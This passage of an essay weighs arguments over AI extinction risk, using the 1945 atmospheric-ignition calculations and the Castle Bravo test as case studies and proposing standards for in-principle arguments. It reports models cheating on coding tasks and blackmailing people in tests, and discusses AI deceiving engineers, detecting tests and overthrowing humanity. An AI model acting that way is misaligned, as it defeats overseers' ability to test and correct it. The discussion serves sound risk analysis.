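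Barnett and colleagues give an example with the opposite lesson. If a colleague brings home-made biscuits to the office, it is logically possible that they are poisoned, and one could even say that most possible motives for sharing food are not generous. Nobody sensible refuses the biscuits for that reason. In both stories, a hidden motive would explain the good behaviour equally well, but people reach different verdicts because they know a lot about investment fraud and about colleagues. Nobody knows nearly as much about how often a well-behaved AI system would turn out to have bad goals, so neither story can settle the question for AI.

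If two theories both predict that AI will behave well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise, good behaviour before then has a likelihood ratio of one and supports neither theory over the other. This is a fair defence against the claim that well-behaved chatbots have refuted the pessimists, but it also means that this behaviour hasn't supported the pessimists' theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of. *IABIED Book Review*, a summary of the arguments on both sides, explains their confidence by comparison with a lottery, where a player who has no idea which number will win can still be nearly sure of losing. The player can be sure because they know how many tickets there are and that the draw is random, whereas people disagree about how many goals an AI could end up with and whether those goals are effectively drawn at random.

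Some of the evidence that both sides discuss can't show which is right. Yudkowsky and Soares list incidents such as models cheating on programming tasks and blackmailing people in tests, and regard them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these behaviours are all recognisably human. Neither side had said beforehand which kinds of misbehaviour its theory ruled out. Another reader of the essay doubted that it matters whether the drives are alien or human, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.

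So a lack of tests is a good reason to be less confident in a theory but not a reason to think it false. A review of the book in Lawfare, a website about law and security, similarly calls the central thesis unproven, because the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system.

Nielsen compares the study of superintelligence to early climate science. Early in the twentieth century, Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions could warm the planet, because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus followed decades of observation. Nielsen thinks the study of superintelligence still relies on toy models, and that moving beyond them may be harder than it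 was in climate science because nobody can calculate what a system much cleverer than people will do.

Nielsen also criticizes both camps. Much writing about the danger is overconfident and mistakes a plausible story for a fact, while many sceptics look for small holes in an argument without learning its best version. Scenarios of mass death are strange and unpleasant to think about, and few people know enough biology, physics and computer security to judge them all. Optimism can also be profitable. Nielsen expects that fixing problems as they arise will work well for some time, even if catastrophe comes later, so worried people will keep seeming wrong. If so, short-term success is weak evidence for either side.

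### Igniting the atmosphere

People sometimes have to rely on an argument because running the test could cause the disaster. Before the first atomic explosion in July 1945, physicists considered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. According to Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller confirmed earlier reassuring calculations by Emil Konopinski, and the test went ahead. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a 1946 report for the Los Alamos laboratory.

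A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. Konopinski and colleagues compared the gains with the losses at each temperature and exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a reaction every time two nuclei touched. Even so, Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes them as finding that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

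They also reported what they called the safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains. It shrank as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6. They found this disquieting, but had further reasons for confidence. Only a bomb far larger than any then under consideration could produce such temperatures. By their figures, it would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take more than a thousand tonnes of completely fissioned fuel. In a large fireball, electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through, which would cool the air even faster.

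The report concludes that there is still a distant chance that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and it recommends more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the same year, Bethe (1946) examined the question for the public and called the concern well taken. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that for the Earth to ignite, the oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the trigger would have to be a bomb of 20 million megatons.

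### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the report, designers at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a bomb. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 released 15 megatons. The predicted yield was five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, six to seven according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and four to eight according to Ord and colleagues. The fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers had counted only on the lithium-6, but the lithium-7 also reacted and added a great deal of energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

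Ord and colleagues see this as a clear case of a model failing although the background theory was sound. But Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, report that the designers had also calculated a maximum yield for safety purposes, and that the actual yield of 15 megatons was within what they thought possible. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had set the distances for aircraft by assuming an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for Los Alamos and a US defence agency, so they had some reason to defend the testers, but they cite documents from the time.

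Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the predicted yield. A later seven-megaton test produced a cloud of similar height and width. At the briefing before Bravo, the commanders judged that no fallout should reach the nearest inhabited atolls, but about 665 islanders received too much radiation. So the margin for the yield worked, but it could not protect against a separate mistake about where the fallout would go.

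Bravo's yield was about two and a half times the prediction. An error of that size in the energy gained from nitrogen would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6. The argument about the atmosphere was stronger than that factor alone would make it, because its assumptions were already exaggerated and ignition required conditions that no bomb could produce. Bravo released less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat that 57-metre ball of air. An argument from theory deserves this much trust when it would survive the sort of mistake experts are known to make. None of the seven arguments about AI has such a margin for its bridging premise.

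### Standards for an in-principle argument

The following standards draw on these successes and failures. Someone who makes an in-principle argument should:

- State the quantifiers. It should be clear whether the claim covers some systems, most or all, and "most" needs a way of counting.
- Label each step as proved, conditional on a named assumption, conjectured or hoped. Jaffe and Quinn asked mathematicians to separate theorems from conjectures, and computer scientists already name their assumptions. "Hoped" is an addition, for steps that a plan needs but nobody has argued for.
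- Write out the bridging premise. Thorstad's complaint about "premise shifting" implies this, as does the distinction that Ord and colleagues draw between a model and its calculations.
- Run the substitution test, as CSER, Guerzhoy, and Belrose and Pope did. The substitute should be a case whose outcome people already know.
- Apply the same test to the opposite conclusion. Ord and colleagues do this once, when they consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil in case it destroys the world. They answer that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.
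- Say who has tried to prove or refute the claim, and whether they would probably have succeeded. Pólya gave conjectures credit for surviving such attempts, and Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat a calculation independently.
- Say what observation would lower confidence. Barnett and colleagues demand this of pessimists. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a theory of rare disasters correctly predicts smaller and more common ones.

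The requirements about quantifiers and the opposite conclusion are new as general rules and are drawn from the seven cases. The standards make it easier to see which step of an argument people disagree about. They don't produce a score, and an argument can meet all of them and still be wrong.

### A worked example: "only one try"

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, people can test and correct it. Once it is strong enough, a failure would leave nobody to correct it, so methods developed on weak systems have to work on a strong one the first time.

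It is hard to deny that some conditions will be untested when the first such system arrives. But to justify near-certainty of disaster, an argument would need something close to the far stronger claim that nothing people learn from weaker systems will carry over.

It also helps to label each step of the argument as a definitional truth, a conjecture or a hope. If people build a series of increasingly powerful systems, and one of them could kill everyone, then there is a first one that could. This is true by definition, however gradual the progress. The claims that people will build such a system and that earlier methods will fail on it are conjectures. Many developers hope that those methods will keep working.

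The bridging premise is that the first system people can't correct differs from the last one they can in ways that make their methods fail. The rest of the argument is equally valid whether the probability of this is 5% or 95%, so it can't be used to estimate that probability. The phrase "one try" is also slightly misleading, because every later system brings another chance of failure.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves provide a case for a substitution test. Engineers can seldom repair a space probe after launch, and conditions in space always differ somewhat from those in the laboratory. Many probes have failed for this reason, but Voyager 1 has been flying since 1977. Having only one try therefore makes failure more likely, but not nearly certain. The first atomic test also allowed only one try, because igniting the atmosphere could not have been undone, and the physicists had good reason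 to expect that it would not ignite. However, neither a probe nor a bomb tries to deceive its engineers, as an AI might, so these cases may make AI safety look easier than it is.

Barnett and colleagues make their own substitution, in which people use genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer. They argue that there would be many stages at which to notice problems before the enhanced humans could defeat everyone else. Nobody has enhanced humans in this way, so the outcome is unknown. Barnett and colleagues reject the book's dragon analogy because dragons don't exist, and the same objection applies to their enhanced humans.

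The opposite conclusion is that developers can make AI safe by repeated correction, as engineers did with cars, planes and electricity. Barnett and colleagues add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This argument needs a bridging premise too, that serious failures will appear while people can still correct them. They support it by noting that Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage. This is a good reason to expect useful warnings, but it doesn't show that the warnings will reveal every fault that matters later. Cars, planes and the early GPT models couldn't have stopped anyone from correcting them, so their record doesn't test the premise.

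The objections from Barnett and colleagues count against a sudden jump in power, but the argument doesn't need one. Neither side has described the gap precisely enough for anyone to prove that it will or won't defeat a given method.

An experiment could still change how confident each side should be. Developers could choose an alignment method using one generation of models, publish a prediction of how the next generation will behave under it, and check the prediction before adjusting anything. Yudkowsky and Soares should become less confident if the method kept working through several large increases in ability, while Barnett and colleagues should become less confident if it kept failing. The result would be weaker evidence if the newer models could detect that they were being tested.
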